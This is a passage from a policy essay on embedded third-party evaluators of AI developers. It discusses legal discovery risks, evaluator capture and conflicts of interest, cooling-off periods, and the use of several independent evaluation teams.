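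Developers also have legal worries. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court might order the same for an evaluator's files. While assessments are voluntary, only companies that invite evaluators in take on this risk. If the terms become too demanding, developers may stop inviting anyone.

This is a serious objection to insisting on every recommended term at once. But a weak assessment can also do harm, because the public may mistake the evaluators' presence for evidence that the company is safe. Publishing the terms, as Transluce has done, reduces that risk even if the terms are no stricter. A law requiring every large developer to accept embedded evaluators would remove the advantage of refusing, although SB 315's yearly audit doesn't clearly require anything so intrusive.

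### Can embedded evaluators stay independent?

Kalkar and colleagues warn that embedding evaluators could lead to capture, in which evaluators come to serve the company they are supposed to check. They note that independent evaluation already depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which largely decide what evaluators test and publish. If working inside the company on its terms becomes normal, evaluators may focus on questions that developers find useful and neglect those that matter to everyone else.

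An evaluator can lose independence without being bribed. After a year of close contact with a developer's engineers, an evaluator may start to find their explanations convincing, or may hope to work there one day. Money can have a similar effect. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. According to that report, Goodfire turned the idea down, which is some evidence of its independence.

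Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. They also suggest cooling-off periods and regular staff rotation. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts and cooling-off periods. Rotating staff is harder, partly because few people are qualified and newcomers lack the detailed knowledge of the company's systems that makes embedding worthwhile. An easier option is for colleagues who don't work at the developer to review the findings regularly.

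A second evaluator examining the same question would be a stronger check, and Brundage and colleagues require several independent teams at AAL-4. OpenAI has invited four organisations, but their tasks overlap only partly, so if one became too lenient, the others might not notice.
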